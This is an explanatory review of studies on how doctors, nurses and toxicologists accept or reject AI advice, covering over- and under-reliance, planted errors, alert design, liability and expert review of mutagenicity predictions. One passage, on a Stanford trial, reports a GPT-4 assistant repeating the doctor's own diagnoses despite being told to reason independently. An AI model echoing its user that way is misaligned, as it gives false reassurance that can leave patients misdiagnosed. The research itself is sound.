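Dislike of AI probably doesn't explain the neglect. About 60% of the radiologists had used AI tools before, and the researchers showed everyone the model's track record and 50 examples of its output. Only 16% of those surveyed afterwards thought the model was inaccurate.

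Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most patients would be best served by either a radiologist alone or the AI alone. This follows from their data, but to act on it, a hospital would have to hide some predictions from its doctors and find someone to take responsibility for X-rays that no doctor had read. The researchers also estimate that a radiologist with AI would be the best choice for many more patients if she correctly combined her own judgment with the AI's prediction. The radiologists in the experiment had limited experience with one model, so the experiment cannot rule out that they would learn to do this with years of practice.

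### Prostate scans under two workflows

Prostate cancer makes a stricter test because a biopsy can confirm the diagnosis, whereas a panel's opinion can be wrong. In *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) had eight practising radiologists look for significant prostate cancer on magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scans, using only test cases with biopsy results.

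In the first study, each radiologist diagnosed 75 patients alone, saw the AI's prediction with any suspicious area outlined, and then gave a final answer. On average, the radiologists correctly diagnosed 63.2% of patients on their own and 66.2% with the AI. The AI alone was right about 69.3%.

The radiologists disagreed with the AI in about 30% of cases and switched to its answer in only a fifth of those. The study's appendix gives enough detail to separate good switches from bad ones:

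| First answer | AI advice | Cases | Radiologist kept her answer | Radiologist switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | 72 | 64 (89%) | 8 (11%) |
| Wrong | Right | 109 | 80 (73%) | 29 (27%) |

The radiologists were good at resisting wrong advice from the AI, mostly because they tended to resist its advice whether it was right or wrong. When their first answer was wrong and the AI was right, they kept their answer almost three-quarters of the time.

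At least 30 days later, the same radiologists read 100 scans, half of them repeats. This time they saw the AI's prediction from the start. Before they began, each radiologist saw her own accuracy without the AI, the AI's accuracy, and how often her changes of mind had been right. They had to answer a question about these figures to continue.

The new arrangement made them follow the AI slightly more often, but their accuracy on the 50 repeated scans barely changed, going from 65.7% to 64.7%. The AI scored 70% on those scans. Chen and colleagues introduced the feedback and the new order together, so either could have had an effect that the other cancelled.

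The radiologists' opinions of the AI did not improve either. In Chen and colleagues' exit surveys, average trust was 3 out of 5 after the first study and 2.5 after the second, by which time they had seen figures comparing their accuracy with the AI's. They complained that the AI missed cancers in one part of the gland and marked harmless areas elsewhere. With only eight people, the fall may be due to chance, but there is no sign that seeing the figures raised their trust. Radiologists may give more weight to the obvious mistakes they remember than to the AI's average accuracy.

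In the second study, radiologists made both missed cancers and false alarms more common by overriding the AI. They caught 15 cancers that it had missed but dismissed 26 that it had caught, and they removed 46 of its false alarms but added 86 new ones. Chen and colleagues suggest that caution partly justifies the radiologists' lower scores, since doctors would rather send a healthy man for a biopsy than miss a cancer. The counts do not support this defence, because overrides that increase both kinds of error have no net benefit, however missed cancers are weighed against needless biopsies.

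In the first study, a majority vote of the eight radiologists' AI-assisted answers was right on 55 of 75 patients, compared with 52 for the AI. Voting helps because the other radiologists usually outvote one radiologist's odd mistake. However, the difference was only three patients, and in the second study the vote was right on one fewer patient than the AI. Few hospitals could also spare eight radiologists for each scan.

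### Endoscopists who ignored correct advice

Barrett's oesophagus is a change in the lining of the gullet that can develop into cancer, and the early signs are easy to miss. Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, analysed how 22 endoscopists judged 96 videos of the condition with and without AI. Laboratory examination of tissue had confirmed every diagnosis.

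The researchers classified 1,034 decisions by whether the endoscopist was right before seeing the AI's advice, whether the AI was right, and whether the final answer was right. In 165 of them, or 16%, the final answer was wrong despite correct AI advice. The endoscopist had already been wrong before seeing the advice in 154 of these, and changed a correct diagnosis to a wrong one in only the other 11. According to the study's abstract, 9% of initially correct diagnoses became incorrect, but the 9% is these 11 cases as a share of the 122 times an endoscopist changed their mind.

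Roser and colleagues attribute the 165 errors to algorithm aversion, which may be too specific. An endoscopist who sticks to a wrong answer may distrust the AI, or she may find it hard to abandon a judgement she has already made. In interviews, participants often couldn't give a reason and said the advice "did not feel right".

The researchers suggest that always following the AI would have made about 16% more diagnoses correct. This overstates the gain, because the endoscopists would also have followed the AI in the 55 cases where it was wrong and they were right. The net improvement would have been 110 cases, or about 11%.

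Applying the override condition to the two prostate studies and the Barrett's study gives strikingly similar results:

| | Prostate, own answer first | Prostate, AI first with feedback | Barrett's oesophagus |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI accuracy | 69.3% | 76.0% | 85.1% |
| Right advice overridden (*f*) | 20% | 18% | 19% |
| Wrong advice overridden (*c*) | 35% | 32% | 36% |
| *c*/*f* | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
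| Needed for overrides to help | 2.3 | 3.2 | 5.7 |
| Doctors' final accuracy | 66.2% | 69.6% | 74.5% |

In each study, the doctors were less than twice as likely to reject wrong advice as right advice. The more accurate the AI was, the more accuracy the doctors lost by overriding it, from three percentage points to almost eleven. With the feedback page, the radiologists overrode the AI less often but were no better or worse at telling right advice from wrong.

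The endoscopists were still more accurate with the AI than without it, when their accuracy was 68.7%, though seeing the same videos a second time may explain part of the gain. The AI's coloured overlay had usually stayed on the suspicious area for more than three seconds when endoscopists corrected a mistake, and had more often flickered when they abandoned a correct diagnosis. An endoscopist who treated flickering as a sign of doubt could better judge when to trust the AI, even without knowing anything else about the model.

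### Brain scans and the cost of disbelief

A trial in *The Lancet Digital Health* found that rejecting correct AI advice did more damage than accepting wrong advice, according to *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, October 2026). The trial's design and number of participants match those in an earlier preprint, *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024).

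Fifty radiologists and 75 novices (other doctors and medical trainees) looked for bleeding in the brain on 50 scans. Each person read every scan three times in separate sessions: without AI, with an AI prediction, and with a prediction plus marks showing where the AI suspected bleeding. The AI's advice was right in 80% of cases.

Both groups rejected too much correct advice, especially when they were uncertain. Correct advice with marks improved accuracy compared with no AI (odds ratio 1.84). For a doctor who would be right 80% of the time alone, this would raise accuracy to about 88%. The marks helped most on difficult scans that showed bleeding. In contrast, the heatmaps that Senoner and colleagues gave radiologists had not helped them find more lung lesions. Reading times did not clearly fall, probably because doctors took time to check the marked areas.

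The finding that under-reliance is worse depends partly on the AI's accuracy. If an AI is right 80% of the time, a doctor who is equally likely to reject correct advice and to follow wrong advice would lose four times as many correct diagnoses through under-reliance as through over-reliance, because correct advice is four times as common. The finding is a fair guide to accurate AI systems, but it does not show that doctors are naturally too sceptical.

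Doctors often seem to rely too little on AI advice when they answer before seeing it. *Calibrating Reliance* reports simulations with more than 300 medical professionals in six diagnostic settings. In this workflow, AI advice raised average accuracy by only two percentage points, and neglecting the advice was a bigger problem than relying on it too much.

Explanations can also make doctors rely on AI too much. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* describes research published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026 in which clinicians did best with the AI's prediction alone. People relied on the AI more when they saw an explanation before forming their own view. The findings suggest asking doctors to commit to an opinion first, but Chen's radiologists stuck to their mistakes when they did this. The better order probably depends on whether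 the AI's errors or the doctors' own are the bigger problem.

### Clinical expertise as a predictor of reliance

Experts should be better at spotting bad advice, and an early experiment supports this. *Would Your Doctor Take AI's Advice?* summarises a 2021 study by Gaube and others, in which 138 radiologists and 127 specialists in internal or emergency medicine diagnosed chest X-rays. Each doctor received advice, some of it wrong, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert.

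After wrong advice, 27% of the radiologists and 41% of the other doctors gave a wrong diagnosis. The radiologists would presumably have made fewer mistakes than the other doctors even without advice, so the gap is not only due to how well each group resisted wrong advice. Radiologists rated advice as worse when it was labelled as coming from an AI, while the less specialised doctors rated it about equally under either label. But both groups were more accurate after good advice whatever its label, so the radiologists' lower ratings of AI advice did not stop them from using it.

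Dratsch and colleagues reported in 2023 that wrong AI suggestions made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate at reading mammograms, though the most experienced were affected least. Expertise therefore offers some protection against over-reliance on AI.

The same independence can lead experts to reject good advice. In the Barrett's study, when endoscopists were initially wrong and the AI was right, the experts switched to the right answer in 28% of cases and the non-experts in 38%. The experts were slightly more accurate before seeing the AI's advice (71% against 68%), but afterwards the two groups were nearly level (74% and 75%). The experts remained more confident throughout. But the study had only four experts, so one who rarely changed their answers could account for much of the difference.

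Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 studies that each had at least 30 health professionals making decisions. Expertise was the factor that researchers had examined most often, and the results were mixed:

| What researchers measured | Studies | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Performance with AI | 17 | Experts and non-experts gained about equally in 9, non-experts gained more in 6, experts gained more in 2 |
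| Attitudes to AI | 5 | Experts trusted AI less or found it less helpful in 4, no relationship in 1 |
| Following AI advice | 10 | Experts followed it less often in 5, no clear relationship in 5 |

Lower trust among experts is the most consistent result, but it rests on only five studies. Results on behaviour were evenly split, although two studies found that experts were less likely to follow incorrect advice.

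The studies may disagree partly because some defined "expert" by years of experience and others by level of training. Experts also have less room to improve, since a doctor who is right 90% of the time alone can gain at most ten percentage points. And counting studies gives a small experiment the same weight as a large one. The safest reading is that a doctor's seniority poorly predicts whether AI will improve her decisions. A hospital would learn more by measuring how often she rejects correct advice and how often she rejects wrong advice.

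### What happens in routine practice

Only two of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed took place in real clinical settings. A larger study, *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026), tracked nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced AI to detect pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. The radiologists read more than 100,000 scans.

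Radiologists agreed with the AI 97% of the time when it found no clot and 84% of the time when it found one. At first they rejected 30% of its positive findings, but by the second year only 12%. This is a much larger change than Chen's feedback page produced, so radiologists may learn something from daily use that they don't learn from a summary of their scores.

It is less clear whether the radiologists learned that the warnings were usually right or simply stopped checking them so carefully. The number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled, which would have given them a reason to question the warnings less. Patient mortality did not change, which is reassuring about major harm, but mortality is too crude a measure to show whether particular overrides were right.

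Some radiologists rejected half of the AI's positive findings, while others accepted nearly all of them. If the AI was about equally accurate for everyone, they can't all have been using it well. Suppose 85 of every 100 positive findings are correct. A radiologist who rejects 50 must be rejecting at least 35 correct ones, even if she also rejects all 15 false ones.

AI can also prompt a doctor to reconsider a decision she has already made. The German PRAIM study (2025) followed a breast-screening system that prompted radiologists to look again at a mammogram they had read as normal if the AI rated it highly suspicious. Radiologists usually kept their original reading, but some of the women whose readings they changed turned out to have cancer. Cancer is rare among women who attend screening, so a radiologist could be right to reject most of these prompts. To judge the rejections, researchers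 would need to know how many of the women whose prompts were rejected later developed cancer.

A second look is most valuable when the AI and the doctor make different mistakes. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* (2025) found this pattern in emergency scans for bleeding in the brain, although the radiologists were clearly better than the AI. They detected 98.9% of bleeds, compared with 95.9% for the AI, and raised false alarms on 0.17% of scans without bleeding, compared with 12.65%. The radiologists missed 12 bleeds and the AI missed 45, but they never missed the same one.

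The study estimates that a radiologist and the AI together could detect at least 99.7% of bleeds. Reaching that figure is harder than adding up their detections, because the radiologist would have to recognise the few warnings that flag bleeds she missed. For every 1,000 clear scans, the AI would produce about 126 false alarms, and she would soon get used to dismissing them. According to the paper's title, the radiologists were already assisted by AI. If they saw its warnings before deciding, they wrongly overrode the AI on the 12 bleeds they missed.

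### Legal liability for disagreeing with AI

A radiologist who rejects an AI warning also has to consider what will happen if the warning was right. In a 2026 experiment with mock jurors, about 75% faulted a radiologist who had read a scan once and disagreed with the AI, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read the scan twice. The experiment measured opinions about a hypothetical case, and a real jury would hear from lawyers and medical experts. Even so, the gap suggests that people judge a radiologist partly by how carefully she seems to have considered the disagreement.

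Fear of blame can discourage an override that would be best for the patient. Let *p* be the probability that the patient has the disease after the radiologist has considered both the scan and the AI's warning. Let *M* be the harm from missing the disease and *F* the harm from an unnecessary follow-up test. Follow-up is in the patient's interest if *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, or

*p* > *F*/(*M* + *F*)

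Now suppose the radiologist expects to suffer an additional cost *L* if she rejects a warning that proves correct. If she gives that cost the same importance as harm to the patient, she will order follow-up whenever

*p* > *F*/(*M* + *L* + *F*)

If a missed disease is 20 times as bad as an unnecessary test, the patient benefits from follow-up when *p* is above 4.8%. With *L* at 30 times the harm of the test, the radiologist orders follow-up whenever *p* is above 2%. If she puts the probability at 3% for each of 100 patients, overriding the AI and skipping the test would be right for them as a group, but she tests all 100, and 97 of them do not have the disease.

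The risk of being sued mainly pushes radiologists to accept the AI's warnings. An unnecessary test can cause anxiety, cost and sometimes injury, but a patient is less likely to sue over it than over a missed cancer. If a radiologist rejects a warning that proves correct, the stored warning could also serve as evidence that she had been told. This pressure matters most with software that raises many false alarms, because its users have to disagree with it often to do their job well.

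A hospital could respond by having radiologists read each scan before and after they see the AI's result, and record the reasons for any disagreement. The mock jurors' answers suggest that reading the scan twice would offer some legal protection, although more than half of them still faulted the radiologist. But it would take time, and the prostate study gives a medical reason for caution. Radiologists who had committed to a diagnosis kept it in four out of five disagreements with the AI, and more than half of the diagnoses they kept were wrong.

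## Doctors and nurses given wrong AI advice

Doctors who read medical images with AI lost accuracy mainly by rejecting good advice. Researchers test how well clinicians detect bad advice by planting errors in it, so they know which recommendations a careful person should reject. The participants were all domain experts, and no study gave data specialists the same task.

### Patients with a false label

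*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two online experiments, the first with 105 physicians and the second with 118. Each physician imagined treating a rare disease with an unproven drug. The physician saw 60 fictional patients, one at a time. An AI had supposedly classified 30 of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as "lowly sensitive". The physician decided whether to treat each patient and then immediately learned whether that patient had recovered.

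The labels were meaningless because both types of patient recovered at the same rate. After the last patient, physicians rated how well the drug worked for each type on a scale from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the recovery rate with the drug minus the rate without it. The researchers measured reliance on the AI by how much the two labels changed physicians' treatment decisions and ratings.

| | Experiment 1, highly sensitive | Experiment 1, lowly sensitive | Experiment 2, highly sensitive | Experiment 2, lowly sensitive |
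|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without the drug | 20% | 20% | 70% | 70% |
| Patients whom physicians treated | 89% | 56% | 78% | 37% |
| Correct rating | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Physicians' average rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 67.6 | 47.2 |

In the first experiment, physicians withheld a useful drug from about 13 of the 30 "lowly sensitive" patients, and about seven fewer patients recovered as a result. In the second, the drug did nothing, but physicians thought it worked moderately well, and better for the patients the AI had recommended treating.

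### What the recovery data showed

To test the labels, a physician had to compare the recovery rates of treated patients of each type. The average physician in the first experiment treated about 27 highly sensitive patients, of whom 19 recovered, and 17 lowly sensitive patients, of whom 12 recovered. The recovery rate was about 70% for both types.

About 19 of the 30 patients labelled highly sensitive recovered, compared with 14 of the 30 others, but only because physicians followed the AI's labels and gave the first group the drug more often. A physician who compared all the patients under each label would therefore have seen misleading evidence that the labels were right.

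This excuse does not apply to the second experiment, because about 21 of 30 patients recovered in each group whatever the physician did. The groups differed only in how many patients both took the drug and recovered, with about 16 in the high-sensitivity group and eight in the low-sensitivity group. Someone who remembered these successes without considering how many patients would have recovered anyway could have come to believe in both the drug and the labels. This fits with the finding that physicians who gave low-sensitivity patients more doses also rated the drug as more effective for them (a correlation of 0.57). But the correlation may also reflect physicians prescribing more of the drug because they already believed in it.

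If the program drew each recovery at random, the recovery rates one physician saw among treated patients in the first experiment could easily have differed by chance by 20 percentage points between types of patient. A physician could reasonably have remained unsure about the labels. But chance would have favoured each type equally often, so it cannot explain why 105 physicians rated the drug 18.5 points higher on average for one type.

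Vinas and colleagues consider a more generous interpretation. Doctors learn to follow established classifications, which usually rest on far more cases than any one doctor will see, and the participants probably assumed somebody had validated this one. That is a good reason to follow the labels at first, but a weaker reason to rate a useless drug at 67.6 after 60 patients, when the instructions had said its effectiveness was unproven.

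The task required comparing four recovery rates, which is closer to data analysis than to medicine. A data specialist or a doctor trained in clinical research might have thought to make that comparison, but the experiments did not test either group separately.

### Invented patients and online recruitment

The researchers invented the disease so that physicians could not rely on previous experience. This isolated how they learned from outcomes, but it also removed the outside knowledge that best justifies an override. The physicians saw no symptoms, test results or medical history. In other ways the task was easier than practice, since doctors rarely see 60 similar patients in a row or learn each result immediately.

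The physicians came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and they reported their own profession. They all confirmed in two further questions that they were doctors, but someone who had lied to get into the study would probably have lied again. The results also may not be specific to AI, because an earlier version of the study with members of the public produced the same pattern even though its instructions did not attribute the classification to AI.

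### Faulty advice from a language model

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a more realistic trial, in which physicians could use their medical knowledge. The researchers gave 44 doctors in Pakistan 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) and ordinary medical references. For a randomly chosen half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

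Doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors' leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the flawed-advice group. If the unaltered recommendations helped both groups equally, the flawed-advice group was right in about 62% of the cases with planted errors.

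Qazi and colleagues inferred over-reliance from this loss of accuracy, but some of the loss may have occurred because these doctors lacked the correct advice that the comparison group received. Suppose a doctor would diagnose 75% of cases correctly alone and 90% with correct advice. If she recognised and ignored every planted error, she would still score only 75% on those cases. The trial had no group working without AI, so it shows that doctors were less accurate with wrong advice than with correct advice, but not how much less accurate they were than they would have been with no advice.

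According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so some doctors in the group assigned flawed advice never saw the errors. The effect on those who did was probably larger than the average.

Training clearly did not make these doctors immune to errors. Whether it helped at all is unknown, because everyone had received it.

A follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), gave some physicians warnings as well as training. It tested 72 trained physicians on six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three. Half of them also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, beside each recommendation, an accuracy rating and a traffic light. Three language models from different families supplied the ratings. That half scored 7.6 points higher than the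 other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The traffic light showed physicians which recommendations to doubt, so the other models may have done much of the error detection. Those models may also detect an error that a researcher planted more easily than one that language models tend to share. If all four models made the same mistake, the light would turn green and make the physician more confident in the wrong recommendation.

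### Nurses who learned the answer after every case

Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses recruited 59 nurses and nine physicians through a paid online panel for a pilot study published in October 2026, *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*. Each participant judged 21 short fictional cases, and the AI's recommendation was right in 10 and wrong in 11. Participants accepted or rejected each recommendation and rated their trust in it. They then learned directly whether it was correct, which was clearer feedback than Vinas's physicians had received, and gained or lost ten points.

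Participants accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations (50%) and rejected 112 of 680 right ones (16%), so they were about three times as likely to reject wrong advice as right advice. Because the AI was wrong in 52% of cases, this was enough for their overrides to help. They made the right choice in 66% of cases, compared with 48% if they had accepted everything.

Participants rated wrong recommendations 0.77 points lower for trust than correct ones on a seven-point scale. They seem to have noticed problems more often than they acted on them, though these averages cannot show that the same person doubted a recommendation and then accepted it.

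Participants showed no sign of detecting errors better after feedback. The first four recommendations were right and the fifth was wrong, and 28 of the 68 participants (41%) accepted it. Participants accepted 51% of the remaining errors, even after seeing the AI fail. However, the cases came in a fixed order, so the later errors may have been harder to spot, and no comparison group worked without feedback.

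Participants may also have learned little from this kind of feedback. They could learn that the AI was often wrong, which was a reason to be more suspicious of all its recommendations, but not how to recognise the next error, which concerned a different patient with a different illness. Berger and colleagues found hints that feedback helps people work with AI, but the benefit probably depends on how similar the cases are.

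The rejection figures are also uncertain. Half of the participants had only 45 seconds for each case, and the researchers counted 50 missing answers as rejections. Without those answers, participants accepted 52% of wrong recommendations and rejected 13% of right ones. Nurses do not normally make all the diagnoses they judged in the study, so their error rates are a poor guide to how often doctors would make the same mistakes.

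### Personal traits and appropriate reliance

Some people might be better than others at telling right advice from wrong. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) looked for traits of such people in a study of 223 dermatologists. Each dermatologist rated 24 skin lesions on a sliding scale from benign to malignant, saw an AI's estimate, and could then change the rating. The AI was wrong about five of the lesions.

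When the dermatologists were wrong and the AI was right, they switched to the right answer only 10% of the time. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer 86% of the time. The study treated estimates near the middle of the scale as wrong, so some of the "wrong" answers were expressions of doubt. The researchers then tested whether questionnaire scores and experience predicted the two rates:

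| Trait | Switching to right advice | Resisting wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Greater tendency to trust technology | More often | Less often |
| More years in dermatology | Less often | More often |
| Enjoying technology | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Feeling in control of technology | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Enjoying difficult thinking | No clear effect | No clear effect |

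None of these traits predicted higher rates in both columns. The first two affected how much advice people accepted, which reduced one kind of error but increased the other.

The effects were also small. Trust in the AI explained about 6% of the variation in how far dermatologists moved towards its advice, close to the figure in the student-support experiment. Küper and colleagues say trust explained 24% of the variation in switching to right advice and 21% in resisting wrong advice, but their test statistics imply about 6% and 4%. Enjoying technology is very different from being trained in data and models, so the study can't show how a data specialist's training would affect reliance.

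### Alerts that Kenyan clinicians could ignore

An AI that often makes mistakes may still help clinicians if they also make many mistakes and the AI catches enough of them. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied 39,849 visits to 15 clinics run by Penda Health in Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship, treat most of the patients.

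Penda's tool, AI Consult, used GPT-4o to check the patient's electronic record each time the clinician finished an important part of it. A green tick meant no concern. A yellow bell offered advice that the clinician could leave unopened. A red alert opened automatically, and the clinician had to acknowledge it before continuing but could still reject the advice. Clinicians therefore kept the final say, which intensive-care staff had also wanted.

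Independent physicians reviewed records from visits with and without the tool. They found that clinicians who had it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, which means avoiding about one diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one treatment error in every 14. These figures imply that clinicians without the tool made a diagnostic error in about a third of visits and a treatment error in more than half, so even an imperfect tool has many errors to correct.

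The organisations that ran the study had an interest in its success. Seven of the 18 authors worked at OpenAI, which made the model, and ten at Penda, which developed the tool. The reviewers were independent, but they judged visits from written records, so an alert that prompted a clinician to write fuller notes could have made her care look better than it was. Among patients whose clinicians had the tool, 3.8% said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant.

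Clinicians also seem to have learned from the alerts. The share of visits in which the AI's first response was red fell from 45% to 35% during the study. Unlike the feedback in the nurses' experiment, each alert explained a specific problem and suggested what to do, and it appeared while the clinician could still correct the problem. This may be why the alerts changed later work, although clinicians may partly have learned to write notes that satisfied the software.

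The tool's design also mattered. Clinicians had to request advice from an earlier version, and they used it in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct suggestions. Penda first tried running the new version's check as the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and was reluctant to change it. Penda moved the check earlier and made red alerts rarer, because clinicians begin to ignore a system that interrupts too often. The benefit grew after managers began actively encouraging staff to use the tool, so the results reflect this encouragement as well as the AI.

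Korom and colleagues planted no errors, so their study provides little evidence of how well clinicians detect bad advice. No safety report described a case in which the AI's advice had actively caused harm. But clinicians can report only the bad advice they recognise, and the other studies suggest that they often fail to recognise it.

A later randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), followed 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics for 14 days to test whether patients benefited. ReachMD reports that the tool improved documentation and treatment planning, but that treatment failed in 2.2% of visits to the 52 clinicians who had it and 2.0% of visits to the 51 who did not. With only about 100 failures in each group, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit or harm.

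Two weeks is also too short to show some benefits. One clinical officer told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool had helped her find signs of a heart defect in an infant she would otherwise have sent home. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis. An infant with an undetected defect might have seemed well for the whole 14 days.

### Whether the doctor or the AI should answer first

AI Consult comments after the clinician has begun to make decisions, whereas Vinas's physicians saw the AI's label first. A Stanford-led trial, reported in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), compared the two orders. Seventy American physicians diagnosed up to six written cases with a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its reasoning with the doctor's. Some physicians saw the AI's analysis first. The others answered alone, pasted their answers into the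 AI along with the case, and could then revise them.

Physicians scored 75% before using the AI, 82% after using it as a second opinion, and 85% when they saw its answer first. The difference between the last two scores could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6 points). On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to patients, physicians who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16). The AI alone scored 87%, so this advantage may only mean that people follow good advice more closely when they see it first, a tendency that would do harm if the advice were bad.

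The trial measured reliance only through changes in scores. After a second opinion, scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. The researchers did not plant errors, so they could not test which order helps doctors detect them.

They found an unexpected problem with letting the doctor answer first. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the doctor's diagnoses appeared in the AI's supposedly independent list 48% of the time when the AI had received the doctor's answers, and 3% when it had not. The doctor's answers sometimes influenced the AI even though it had been instructed to disregard them.

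Agreement between a doctor and an AI is much less informative if the AI tends to repeat the doctor's answer. Suppose there are two possible diagnoses, and the doctor is right 75% of the time and the AI 85%. If their errors are independent and they agree, the diagnosis is right about 94% of the time. If the AI only repeats the doctor's answer, they always agree, but the diagnosis is still right only 75% of the time. The doctor would then feel reassured even when she was wrong.

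Software could avoid both kinds of influence by having the AI analyse the case before it receives the doctor's answer, then hiding the result until the doctor has committed to a diagnosis. The doctor might still stick to her first answer, as the dermatologists did, but any disagreement would be with a second opinion formed independently of hers.

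## Expert review of computer predictions in drug regulation

An international guideline on drug impurities that may damage DNA lets toxicologists overrule a computer's prediction about an impurity. They must give their reasons in writing, which a regulator may check, whereas a doctor can often reject an AI's diagnosis without explaining why. European regulators have also drafted rules on AI in medicines factories, including how companies should supervise people who act on a model's output. Although the rules call for expert review, evidence that it catches errors is limited.

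### How software predicts whether an impurity damages DNA

Making a drug leaves small amounts of other chemicals in it, such as by-products and leftover ingredients. Some of these impurities may be mutagenic, meaning they damage DNA in a way that can lead to cancer. The standard laboratory check is the Ames test, which exposes bacteria to a chemical and counts the mutations.

Testing every impurity would be slow, and some impurities are only theoretical products of a reaction. A company without adequate test data can therefore start from the impurity's chemical structure under ICH M7, a guideline from the International Council for Harmonisation, which sets common standards for drug regulators and companies. The guideline recommends running two kinds of model.

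A rule-based model uses rules written by experts to search a molecule for *structural alerts*, fragments that chemists have linked to a known way of damaging DNA. A statistical model learns from chemicals with known test results and estimates how likely a new one is to be mutagenic. *Mutagenicity Assessment Under ICH M7*, a guide from the software company Instem, describes the two as independent lines of evidence. They may be less independent than the guide suggests, because experts can base the rules on the same published tests used to train the statistical model.

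If neither model flags the impurity as a concern, the company can treat it as non-mutagenic. But a toxicologist may use expert knowledge to overrule any prediction, whether positive, negative or unclear, if she explains why and provides supporting information.

### A conflicting pair of predictions

Suppose the rule-based model finds no alert in an impurity, but the statistical model gives an 80% probability that it is mutagenic. The statistical model bases this figure on one fragment, a benzene ring carrying a chlorine atom and an amide group. Four of the five chemicals in its training data that contain this fragment are mutagenic, and the toxicologist looks up all five.

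| Chemical (invented) | Nitro group on the ring | Ames test |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C and D | Yes | Mutagenic |
| E | No | Not mutagenic |
| The impurity | No | Not tested |

She knows that a nitro group on such a ring is a well-known structural alert, because enzymes in the bacteria can turn it into something that binds to DNA. The four mutagenic chemicals all have a nitro group and the impurity doesn't, so they are weak evidence about it. That leaves only chemical E. She searches the literature and finds six more chemicals that have the fragment but no nitro group, all of which tested negative.

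Seven negative results out of seven would still be compatible with up to about 35% of such chemicals being mutagenic (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval), so the count alone is a weak reason to overrule the model. Her case is much stronger once she adds that a known chemical mechanism explains all four positive results and that she can find nothing else in the impurity that is likely to react with DNA.

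A data specialist could have noticed that the fragment and the nitro group almost always occurred together in the training data, so the model couldn't separate their effects. But she would probably need a chemist to tell her which one damages DNA.

The rule-based model can also raise an alert when the statistical model predicts a negative result. The toxicologist would then look for another feature of the molecule that blocks the dangerous reaction, and for closely related compounds that have the same alert but tested negative. If she found neither, she would have little basis for dismissing the alert.

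A model may make no clear prediction if its evidence conflicts or the impurity is outside its *applicability domain*, the range of chemicals for which its developers consider it reliable. The lack of a clear prediction doesn't mean the impurity is safe, so the reviewer has to assess it herself from similar chemicals and likely reactions.

### Whether expert review makes the predictions more accurate

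Companies often judge these methods by *negative predictivity*, the share of "non-mutagenic" predictions that prove right. A white paper written while regulators were developing M7, *Use of in silico systems and expert knowledge for structure-based assessment*, compared two surveys of American and European drug companies. Most companies relied mainly on a rule-based model, and negative predictivity was at least 78% at all of them. It often rose above 90% when they added expert review, a second model or both.

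That result doesn't separate the expert's contribution from the second model's. *In silico methods combined with expert knowledge rule out mutagenic potential* (Dobo, Greene and colleagues, 2012), an industry survey, found that when experts interpreted the output, using several models was not significantly more accurate than using one. The expert may therefore have supplied much of what a second model would have added. The survey may also have been too small to detect a modest difference.

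These surveys measured outcomes, but negative predictivity is an awkward way to compare companies because it depends on the share of their impurities that are mutagenic. Suppose a model performs equally well at two companies, detecting 70% of mutagenic impurities and correctly clearing 80% of harmless ones. If 200 of the first company's 1,000 impurities are mutagenic, the model clears 640 harmless impurities and 60 mutagenic ones, so its negative predictivity is 91%. If 400 of the second company's 1,000 impurities are mutagenic, the model clears 480 harmless impurities and 120 mutagenic ones, so its negative predictivity is 80%.

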